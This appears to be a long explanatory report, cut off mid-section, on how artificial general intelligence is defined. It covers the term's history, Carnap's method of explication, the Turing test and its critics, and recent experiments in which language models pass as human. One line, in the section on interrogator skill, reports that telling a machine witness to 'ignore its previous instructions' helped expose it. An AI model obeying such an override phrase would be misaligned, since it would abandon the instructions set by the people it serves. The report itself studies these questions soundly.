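# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and when disputes about them are empty

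## What AGI is supposed to mean, and how a definition can miss

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at some stated level. People who use the term agree on little else. They differ over which tasks count, how well the system must do them, and whether it must be able to learn new ones after its makers have finished with it. These differences matter because companies such as OpenAI present AGI as their ultimate goal, and because informed people give opposite verdicts on the same machines. Four academics writing in *Nature* hold that generally intelligent systems already exist, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, thinks there is no such thing as general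 intelligence, in machines or in people.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. The paper discusses how self-replicating factories and automated arms production could upset the balance between great powers. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant machines that match or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that they need not be conscious, because he cared whether they could replace human brains in jobs like running a mine, piloting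 an aeroplane or planning a battle.

AI researchers took no notice, and the term reached them separately. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause offence, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. Someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper some years later.

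The name caught on as a complaint about the field. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines and drifted into building ones for single tasks, with the chess computer Deep Blue as the main example. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for one task or a small family of tasks. She points out that much of that narrow work later helped advance the broader goal.

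Goertzel and Pennachin meant something slightly different by AGI than Gubrud had. Their book, as quoted in the compilation *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, says an AGI system has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves varied problems in varied contexts, and learns to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built. This definition excludes a machine that runs mines and plans battles without understanding itself, which Gubrud would have counted as AGI. So before most researchers had heard of the term, it already had two meanings, one about replacing people at work and one about what kind of mind the system has.

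Two older phrases are still used as near-synonyms for AGI. One is "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used for machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. Goertzel objected to it for two reasons. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed unfair to systems like Deep Blue, which was strong at chess. And philosophers already used "strong AI" in a different sense. John Searle had introduced it in 1980 for the thesis, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Because that thesis concerns what goes on inside the machine, someone can reject it and still expect AI that does every job a human can.

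"Human-level AI" is closer in meaning, but it makes humans the standard of comparison. Goertzel (2007) disliked the phrase, and he later wrote that AGI has no essential tie to human characteristics and that researchers use the human level because it gives them something concrete to compare with. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wanted to drop "AGI" and keep "human-level AI", because he thought human intelligence is itself highly specialised and nothing deserves the word "general". Goertzel partly agrees, writing that no real system will ever be totally general, though some can be more general than others.

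### Breadth and level

Most disputes over the term conflate a system's breadth (how many kinds of task it can do) with its level (how well it does them), though the two can vary separately. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but can do nothing else. The first chatbots built on large language models would attempt nearly any written task but did many of them badly. Large language models are neural networks (programs with billions of adjustable numbers) that developers train on enormous quantities of text. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment more likely next time. Because the text covers contract law, cookery, computer code and much else, the model picks up some ability in all of them.

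In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris turned the distinction into a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other has six grades: no AI, "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". The team rated ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI, meaning that it performs about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The grid makes it harder to confuse the axes, but as Scientific American notes, the team did not specify which tasks to test or how many a system must manage before it counts as general. A calculator is easy to tell apart from a chatbot, but most of the disputed systems fall somewhere between the two, or rank high on both axes with gaps in their abilities.

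The confusion is common in print. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, treats superintelligence, AGI and strong AI as three names for an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in every relevant domain. This definition specifies a level of ability as well as breadth, and it is much more demanding than Gubrud's or Goertzel's. A reader who uses it will find it absurd to say that AGI has arrived, even though someone who counts an "emerging" general system as AGI may think it arrived years ago.

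A system's level is also rarely a single number, because AI systems tend to have a "jagged profile", with abilities far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should expect this of machines, including surprising errors in domains where they otherwise excel. Gubrud made a similar prediction in 1997, writing that AI would probably be only roughly human-like and would bypass human equivalence. Jagged profiles make AGI harder to define. Suppose there are ten tasks, each worth 100 points. One system scores 95 on nine of them and 5 on the tenth, while another scores 86 on all ten. Both average 86. Under a definition based on the average, the two systems are equal, but under one that requires at least 80 on every task, only the second qualifies. Whoever writes the definition has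 to choose between these rules, because the facts about the systems don't determine which one to use.

Scores of this sort come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and prompts (written instructions) during the test. A language model that makes mistakes in long multiplication will make far fewer if the harness includes a calculator, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Anyone who says that a system has met a definition should therefore say whether the system was the model alone or the model with its harness.

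### The plucked chicken

The classic story of a definition going wrong is in book 6 of Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (*Lives* of the Greek philosophers, translated by R. D. Hicks, 1925). Plato defined man as "an animal, biped and featherless", and was applauded. Diogenes of Sinope, the Cynic philosopher, plucked a fowl, brought it into the lecture-room and said, "Here is Plato's man." The clause "having broad nails" was then added to the definition, though Laertius does not say by whom. The scene may never have taken place, as World History Encyclopedia's *The Life of Diogenes of Sinope in Diogenes Laertius* dates Laertius to the third century CE, more than five hundred years later.

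This report uses "the Diogenes problem" to mean that something meets a definition but lacks what the definer wanted to capture. The name is not an established technical term in philosophy or AI research. Definitions can miss in different ways, which call for different remedies.

A definition can be too wide from the start. Kurzweil describes narrow AI as performing a specific function "that once required human intelligence to perform". That description is fine for narrow AI, but it would fail as a test of general intelligence. Arithmetic once required human intelligence, so a calculator would pass.

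A definition can also be too narrow. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "strict AGI" for what she regards as the standard view, that an AGI must be behaviourally indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Turing's proposal to judge machines by whether people can tell them from humans in conversation is related. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, discussing Schneider's work, point out that a machine might equal humans overall but have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses. It would fail this definition because it was unlike us. Even a system that outdid humans at every one of these tasks would fail, because nobody would mistake it for a human.

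The remaining kind of failure is harder to foresee. A definition sorts every past case correctly but breaks once people build something to meet it. Chess is the plainest AI example. While only humans played chess well, strong play was fair evidence of a capable mind, since every strong player could also hold a conversation, find the way home and learn a trade. A rule that counted chess mastery as proof of general intelligence would have produced no false positives. Then engineers at IBM built Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could do none of those other things. Diogenes's fowl is another example. The Academy's definition may have worked for every creature anyone in Athens was likely to meet before Diogenes deliberately produced an exception.

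When the standard moves after an episode like this, AI builders tend to object. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, reputedly complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. The complaint is sometimes fair. But people who stopped treating chess as the peak of intellect after Deep Blue had also learned that skill at chess can exist without other intellectual abilities. A revision is honest if the critic can name a missing ability that one could test for, and goalpost-moving if the only objection is that a machine did it.

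Even when nobody is trying to exploit a definition, a machine can meet it without having the abilities it was meant to capture. Language models now score above the human average on IQ tests. In humans, such a score may go with wider abilities, though psychologists dispute how far. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this link holds, at best, for one species and one type of capacity. Mitchell makes a similar point about the bar exam and the SAT. A model may have been trained on so much related material that a high score reflects recall, in which case the score isn't evidence that the model can do what a person with the same score could.

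This third failure is the most worrying for an engineering target. An author can find out that a definition is too wide or too narrow by checking it against existing cases, and can fix it quickly. A definition that fails only when people build to it looks sound until they have spent the money. Adopting the definition as a goal causes the problem, because a team then looks for the cheapest system that satisfies the wording, and that system may lack the qualities that usually accompanied the measured feature. This problem is closely related to Goodhart's law in economics, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

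*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) proposes dropping AGI as the field's guiding aim in favour of more specific goals, a plurality of approaches and a wider range of people choosing the goals. The advice is sensible, but specificity alone does not solve the Diogenes problem. Beating the world chess champion was a very specific goal, and it still had the problem. A goal avoids it when people want the very thing the goal describes, as people who buy a calculator want sums. The problem arises when a test measures a proxy for some other capability that we want to know about, as nearly every proposed test of AGI does.

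### A standard for judging definitions

If no definition is simply the true one, there has to be some other way to prefer one to another. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked one out in 1950, in *Logical Foundations of Probability*. He called the procedure explication: one takes an inexact concept and replaces it with a more exact one that can do its work in some theory. First comes an informal clarification of what one is trying to capture, with clear cases for and against. Then comes the replacement, with explicit rules for its use. Carnap listed four marks of a good replacement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology* and Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, both set out:

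- Similarity: one can use the new concept in most of the places where the old one served.
- Exactness: the rules for applying it are clearer than before.
- Fruitfulness: it figures in many laws or generalisations.
- Simplicity: its rules, and the laws that use it, are no more complicated than they need to be.

All four come in degrees, and simplicity mostly serves to choose between candidates that do well on the others.

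Carnap's favourite illustration is the word *fish*, which once covered whales in everyday use. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept with a narrower one, roughly that of a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which excludes whales. Carnap thought the loss of similarity to the everyday concept was worthwhile, because far more is true of all cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates than of everything that swims in the sea.

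Carnap's own work on scientific confirmation shows a further possibility, that one word can hide two concepts. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is now probable, so that P(H given E) exceeds some threshold, or only that E has raised the probability of H, so that P(H given E) is greater than P(H). If an experiment raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1 to 20 per cent and the threshold is 50 per cent, it confirms the hypothesis in the second sense but not the first. Carl Hempel had shown that plausible-looking principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other, and Carnap traced this absurdity to a mixture of the two senses. "AGI" may similarly mix two concepts, the breadth of a system's abilities and their level.

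Peter Strawson objected that a philosopher who replaces a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many problems exist because the old words are vague, and that these problems ought to disappear. Strawson's worry is a serious one for AGI. Someone who defines AGI as a score of 90 on a certain benchmark has an exact concept, but may well no longer be talking about what everyone else wanted to know. The demand for similarity is meant to rule out such definitions. At a minimum, a definition of AGI should exclude the calculator but not the abilities of an ordinary competent adult.

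Exactness in a definition of AGI is easier to achieve and less useful than it looks. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence*, observes that defining AGI by comparison with human performance is intuitive but anthropocentric and hard to quantify. In Carnap's terms, such a definition does well on similarity and poorly on exactness. One can always produce a number by listing tasks and assigning weights, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that for any such formula there will be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result. Two assessors who use the same formula will agree, but we learn little about the machine from their agreement.

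The choice of definition therefore depends mostly on fruitfulness. Carnap had scientific laws in mind, but for AGI, a definition is fruitful if learning that a system meets it helps predict something else the system can do. Chess mastery fails this test, because knowing that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov didn't help anyone predict whether it could read a contract. The prediction must also hold for systems built to meet the definition, since a determined builder can break a correlation that holds among humans, or among machines whose makers had never heard of the test. Adding clauses like "broad nails" doesn't solve this problem. Each new clause excludes the last counterexample but makes the definition less simple, and it doesn't help predict what else the next system to pass can do unless it picks out something that other abilities depend on.

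## The Turing test as a definition of machine intelligence

The Turing test is the oldest well-known way of deciding whether a machine is intelligent. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and with a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. Language models have passed several versions of the test, but the debate over whether AGI exists has continued much as before.

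### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that if the meaning of "think" lay in how people commonly use the word, the way to answer would be a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll. He thought this absurd and replaced the question with one about a game, without offering his own definition of "think".

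Turing's imitation game is first played by a man, a woman and an interrogator. The man and woman sit apart from the interrogator and communicate by teleprinter, so the interrogator can't hear their voices. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is the man. The man tries to cause a mistake, so if the interrogator asks about hair, he may write that his longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help, but she gains nothing by writing that she is the real woman, because the man can write that too. Turing then supposed that a machine takes the man's part, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The machine does well if interrogators do no better against it than against the man. Most later versions replaced that comparison with a fixed percentage.

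Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. This is the percentage people quote most often. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object to treating it as a pass mark, and they have a good case. A machine could fulfil the forecast even if interrogators identified it correctly seven times out of ten. Turing also said in a 1952 radio discussion that no machine would pass for at least a hundred years, which makes little sense if his fifty-year forecast described a pass.

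It is less clear whether Turing meant the game as a definition. In *The Essential Turing* (2004), the historian of computing Jack Copeland quotes Turing's student Robin Gandy, who remembered Turing reading passages of the paper aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) presents the game as a reply to Turing's critics and the choice of conversation as a concession to them. But it also finds that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other founders of AI took a "Turing definition of thinking" from the game. The philosopher Ned Block calls the game an especially influential behaviourist definition of intelligence, one based only on what a system does. The founders' reading matters more for the later history, because people built machines with it in mind.

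The main argument for the test is that nobody has to list the relevant abilities in advance, because conversation can cover almost any subject. An interrogator can request a sonnet, then a sum, then an explanation of why the second line of the sonnet doesn't scan, and can follow up wherever an answer is weak. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) contrasts this with current benchmarks, most of which cover a narrow range and don't allow follow-up questions. The interrogator also needs no theory of what a mind is. We already judge one another by what we say and do, and Turing thought that if we cannot tell the machine from the person, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

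### Four objections

Defining intelligence as the ability to pass the Turing test implies both that anything that passes is intelligent and that anything intelligent would pass. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block wrote that Turing was willing to settle for the first claim, but argued that even this claim is false.

Block began with the version that defines intelligence as passing the test. This operational definition replaces a concept with a measuring procedure and treats the procedure as infallible, so a machine that fools a drowsy judge is intelligent by definition. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass would exclude lucky passes. But the result would still depend on the judge, since a sharp judge may detect an intelligent machine by its "machinish" style and a gullible one may accept a mindless program. Block therefore gave his opponents the best version he could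 construct, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any remark, with no judge involved.

Block's counterexample is a machine that looks up all its replies. Suppose programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. There are finitely many, since a keyboard has finitely many keys and people type at a finite speed. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and sends the second line. After the judge's reply, it finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and sends the fourth. The machine can discuss anything for an hour, yet Block thought it plainly has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

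Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, the list would need replies for 1,000^30 = 10^90 sequences of remarks, about ten billion times the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The test therefore keeps much of its value as evidence, but the definition still fails, because a definition has to give the right answer in merely possible cases as well. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the language models that Jones and Bergen tested, has about 405 billion adjustable numbers, so it cannot be working through a list like Block's, though it may have memorised a great deal.

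Philosophers also dispute whether the example works in principle. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. One possible argument for this is that a list finished yesterday contains nothing about this morning's news, and that the machine stops replying when the hour is up. Block could lengthen the list, but a defender of the test could then lengthen the conversation.

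In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the shapes of the characters and pass back others. The rulebook is so good that the people outside take his answers for a native speaker's. The man understands none of it, and Searle held that a computer is in the same position because it too only handles symbols by their form. Many critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese.

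If Searle is right, the test fails as a definition of thinking. His argument implies much less about AGI in Gubrud's sense, which requires only that a machine can replace human brains in their jobs. A room that answers every question about running a mine as well as an engineer does could take over the engineer's desk work, whether or not anything in it understands mining. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, reply to both Searle and Block that fluent conversation takes more competence than the charge of surface mimicry implies. That supports the test as evidence of competence but doesn't answer Searle's argument, because he granted the competence but denied that there was any understanding.

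Robert French made nearly the opposite complaint in 1990. He accepted that a machine which passed would be intelligent, but thought that only something that had lived a human life could pass. His interrogator asks about associations that people form without noticing, such as whether "Flugblogs" would be a good name for a breakfast cereal. The interrogator puts the same questions to a sample of people beforehand, then picks as the human the witness whose answers are closer to theirs. An intelligent alien would fail, so French concluded that the test detects human intelligence and that failing it is weak evidence of a lack of intelligence in general.

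French's argument against the second claim, that anything intelligent would pass, still seems right. His expectation about machines has held up less well, since Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing language models. They suggest this is because the training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. However, in a Turing test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen cite, a language model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. French's procedure has interrogators survey people beforehand. Neither experiment did this, so the procedure may still work where casual questions fail.

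Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected to the test as a research goal in "Turing Test Considered Harmful" (1995). They argued that success consists in finding no difference between machine and human, which is an awkward result to base a science on, and that the goal directs effort towards imitating people when useful machines would often be unlike them. These objections hold even if everything that passes is intelligent. It is less clear how much harm the test did. Chatbot competitions rewarded tricks, but the large AI companies do not seem to have built their models to pass it. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model without special instructions would fail at once by identifying itself as an AI.

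### From ELIZA to the Winograd schemas

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a very simple program from 1966, showed that short conversations are weak evidence of intelligence. ELIZA imitates a psychiatrist by searching each message for words on a ranked list and rearranging the sentence into a reply. Since "father" ranks above "everybody", a user who types "My father is afraid of everybody" gets a question about fathers. If the message contains no listed word, ELIZA returns to something the user said earlier or uses a stock remark. Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA alone. But it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it, so the result depends on the judge's suspicion as well as on the machine. Because ELIZA was a real program, its success counts against the test as evidence of intelligence in a way that Block's imaginary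 machine does not.

The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test contest held from 1991 to 2019. As Temtsin and colleagues recount, the best chatbot each year won a bronze medal. The organisers reserved a silver medal and $25,000 for a chatbot that fooled half the judges in the three-player game, and a gold medal and $100,000 for one that passed a version requiring a robot body. Conversations lasted between 5 and 25 minutes, and the organisers never awarded the silver or gold medal.

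The most famous claim of a pass came from a different event, held in 2014 to mark the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman persuaded about a third of the judges that it was human, and the organisers announced that it had passed because they took Turing's 70 per cent forecast as the criterion. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Temtsin and colleagues think this may have made the judges more tolerant, which is plausible because a boy writing in his second language can misunderstand a question or know nothing about a subject without seeming less human.

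By then some researchers wanted a test in which adopting a persona would not help. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) mention the Winograd schema challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, among the alternatives. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve easily. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar alone doesn't determine the answer, and the designers tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by counting which words tend to occur together. Every question has a right answer, so the test doesn't depend on a judge who could be fooled. Random guessing gets about half the questions right.

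Machines met the challenge in less than ten years. By 2019, language models fine-tuned on similar problems were answering more than 90 per cent correctly, but few people thought that machines had acquired common sense. Levesque had removed the gullible judge but was still using a proxy, so his test is another case of the Diogenes problem. People who can resolve the pronoun generally know about trophies and suitcases, but a system trained on enough text can resolve it too, and we don't know how much that system knows about either object.

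### The experiment of Jones and Bergen

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known Turing test of language models. Their results first circulated in 2025, and the peer-reviewed version appeared in May 2026. They used the three-party form, in which an interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time and must decide which is the human. In the two-party form, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human, so a generous interrogator can accept everyone. The three-party form prevents this because the interrogator can pick only one of the two witnesses.

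The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and sent the first message in each. Messages could have at most 300 characters, and the machine replied after a short delay that depended on the length of its reply. After five minutes at most, the interrogator chose which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

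The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA, included to check whether the interrogators were paying attention. Jones and Bergen told every language model in its prompt that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with a persona prompt, which added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

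| Witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators are not significantly better than chance at finding the human. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both passed with the persona, in both groups. The criterion has the weakness that Hayes and Ford described, since a small or careless experiment can also find no difference. ELIZA's low score answers part of that worry, because it shows that the interrogators could spot a poor imitation. LLaMa's result with undergraduates is still imprecise, since 49 wins in 108 games is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about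 36 to 55 per cent. The evidence for GPT-4.5 is stronger, because it won significantly more than half of its games in both groups.

The table also shows that the 70 per cent forecast sets a low standard. It corresponds to a win rate of 30 per cent. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both exceeded that rate overall without the persona, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, fell less than three points short of it among the Prolific participants.

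A win rate above 50 per cent is odd if the aim is to be indistinguishable from a human. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that, by the logic of the test, a machine should never outperform people, so the best possible result is 50 per cent. This objection has some force, because an interrogator who always reversed their first choice would have correctly identified GPT-4.5 with its persona 73 per cent of the time. Its conversation therefore differed from a human's in some way that interrogators responded to, but they took the difference as a sign of being human. Jones and Bergen answer that people also vary, and that some humans would regularly beat others at seeming human. In their view, the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person and departs from the interrogator's idea of an AI. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because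 it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

The models did not robustly pass without the persona prompt. GPT-4.5 fell from 73 to 36 per cent with a plainer prompt that still explained the game. One could conclude that Jones and Bergen passed the test, since the model was carrying out their plan. They reply that every program needs instructions, ELIZA included, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Both points are true. But they also acknowledge that the models could not easily work out for themselves how to seem human. An intelligent actor presumably could, just as a person who had to pass as an introverted teenager could normally choose the slang without help.

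### Longer games and stricter rules

Critics of the study thought its five-minute games were too short, so Jones and Bergen ran it again with 205 Prolific participants and 15-minute games. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. The median conversation now had 22 messages, and interrogators still did no better than chance at telling the two language models from humans.

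Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They set no time limit, put the players in separate rooms, and also ran Turing's man-and-woman game. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, but identified the man in only 16 of the 37 man-and-woman games. The team concludes that claims that a machine has passed the test are premature, and suggests that short time limits may explain the earlier successes. Their data give that explanation little support. Games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right.

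The model and its prompt are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the closely related GPT-4o also lost most of its games in San Diego. The New Zealand prompt told the model to answer in formal language, in at most two sentences, and with frequent grammatical errors, whereas Jones and Bergen's prompt called for slang.

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen had 36 people play the three-party game in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail because it had been trained on far less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. To address the question of who deserves credit for the persona, they had the model write its own prompt. The prompt described a student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who forgets details and avoids lists and balanced arguments. Of the judges' final verdicts, 17 were right,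 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges, and they were right in only two of them.

These games took between 30 and 100 minutes rather than five, but each participant was answering someone else's questions while asking their own, and the median judge asked only five questions. The software also told the model how long the human's answer was so that the model could match it. With only 36 games, the result is consistent with judges having a true success rate as high as two in three. The study shows that the model can pass outside English and without a persona written by researchers, but it provides much less evidence about how the model would perform under long questioning.

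None of these experiments used expert interrogators. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science and philosophy students because Turing had said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. A contribution to the workshop proceedings on theory of mind instead proposes a first round to find the people who are best at telling humans from machines, and a second in which only they judge. This would be a better test of whether there is any difference to detect. The San Diego data provide weak evidence that skill could matter, because interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried either. But knowing more about language models or using chatbots more often made no consistent difference to accuracy.

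The strictest rules for a Turing test with money at stake come from a bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the test by 2029, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the terms. Three judges each interview the computer and three humans for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours per trial. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two of the humans.

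Two hours is much longer than five minutes, but the panel is small. If each judge independently had a one-in-three chance of being fooled, the machine would fool two or more of them in about 26 per cent of trials. A session has at least three trials, and the general rules do not state how many the computer must win. If one win were enough, the machine would meet the first condition in about 59 per cent of three-trial sessions. The ranking condition makes a fluke less likely. A committee with one member from each side is supposed to settle the details.

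The bet is apparently still undecided. Kurzweil stood to gain from a lenient reading, but he found Goostman lacking in 2014. Matthew_Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, was still open in October 2025. No one seems to have given the newest models even the ordinary test. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) listed only evidence from earlier GPT models under the imitation game.

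### What passing predicted

If the test were a good definition in Carnap's sense, learning that a system had passed would help predict what else it can do. The San Diego results suggest that it helps very little. GPT-4.5 passed with the persona prompt and fell well short without it, though it knew the same chemistry and could write the same programs in both conditions. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it can translate a letter or summarise a contract and ELIZA can only rearrange its user's sentences. The test therefore does not measure the breadth or quality of a system's abilities.

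Passing the test does predict a narrower ability, which is to take a person's place in a short written exchange without the other party noticing. Jones and Bergen think this matters for fraud, misinformation and jobs that consist of brief conversations. People worried about these things have good reason to keep running the test, and to run it on the model together with its prompt, since a fraudster would use both.

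The Turing test had problems as a definition of intelligence before any machine passed it. French's alien shows that something intelligent could fail, and most people who consider Block's machine agree that something unintelligent could pass. The test has also become weaker evidence of intelligence. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, which were hard for machines in 1950. In the San Diego tests, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, and not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human. To pass now, a machine has to hide much of what it can do, so the score stops rising with ability at about the point where AGI becomes an interesting question.

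The claim that researchers have only run the test too weakly is partly right. Eight messages are too few for the probing that made open conversation attractive as a test, and a machine that passed after two hours with skilled judges would have shown more than GPT-4.5 did. What it had shown would depend on how the judges used the time. For example, a judge might explain a newly invented card game, play twenty hands and see whether the witness improved. Improvement would be good evidence of an ability to learn, but the judge could get the same evidence without comparing the machine to a human witness or having it pretend to be a person.

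## Formal definitions: reaching goals and learning new skills

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence mathematically, without a human judge. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it by how well an agent reaches goals across every environment that a computer could simulate. François Chollet defines it by how little built-in knowledge and practice a system needs to become good at something new. Chollet's definition led to the ARC-AGI puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on them in September 2026, depending on the software around it.

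### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. The environment sends the agent an observation and a number called the reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the agent should always guess one head,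 which is right half the time. If each coin landed heads nine times in ten, two heads would come up 81 per cent of the time, and an intelligent agent would learn to guess two.

Legg and Hutter use rewards because a machine may not understand a task explained in words. Animal trainers use rewards for the same reason. But a low total reward can mean either that the agent could not do the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

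The agent's result in an environment is its expected total reward there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. They include every environment that a computer program could simulate, even those with random events. There are infinitely many such environments, so the results cannot all have equal weight.

Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average, so Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight.

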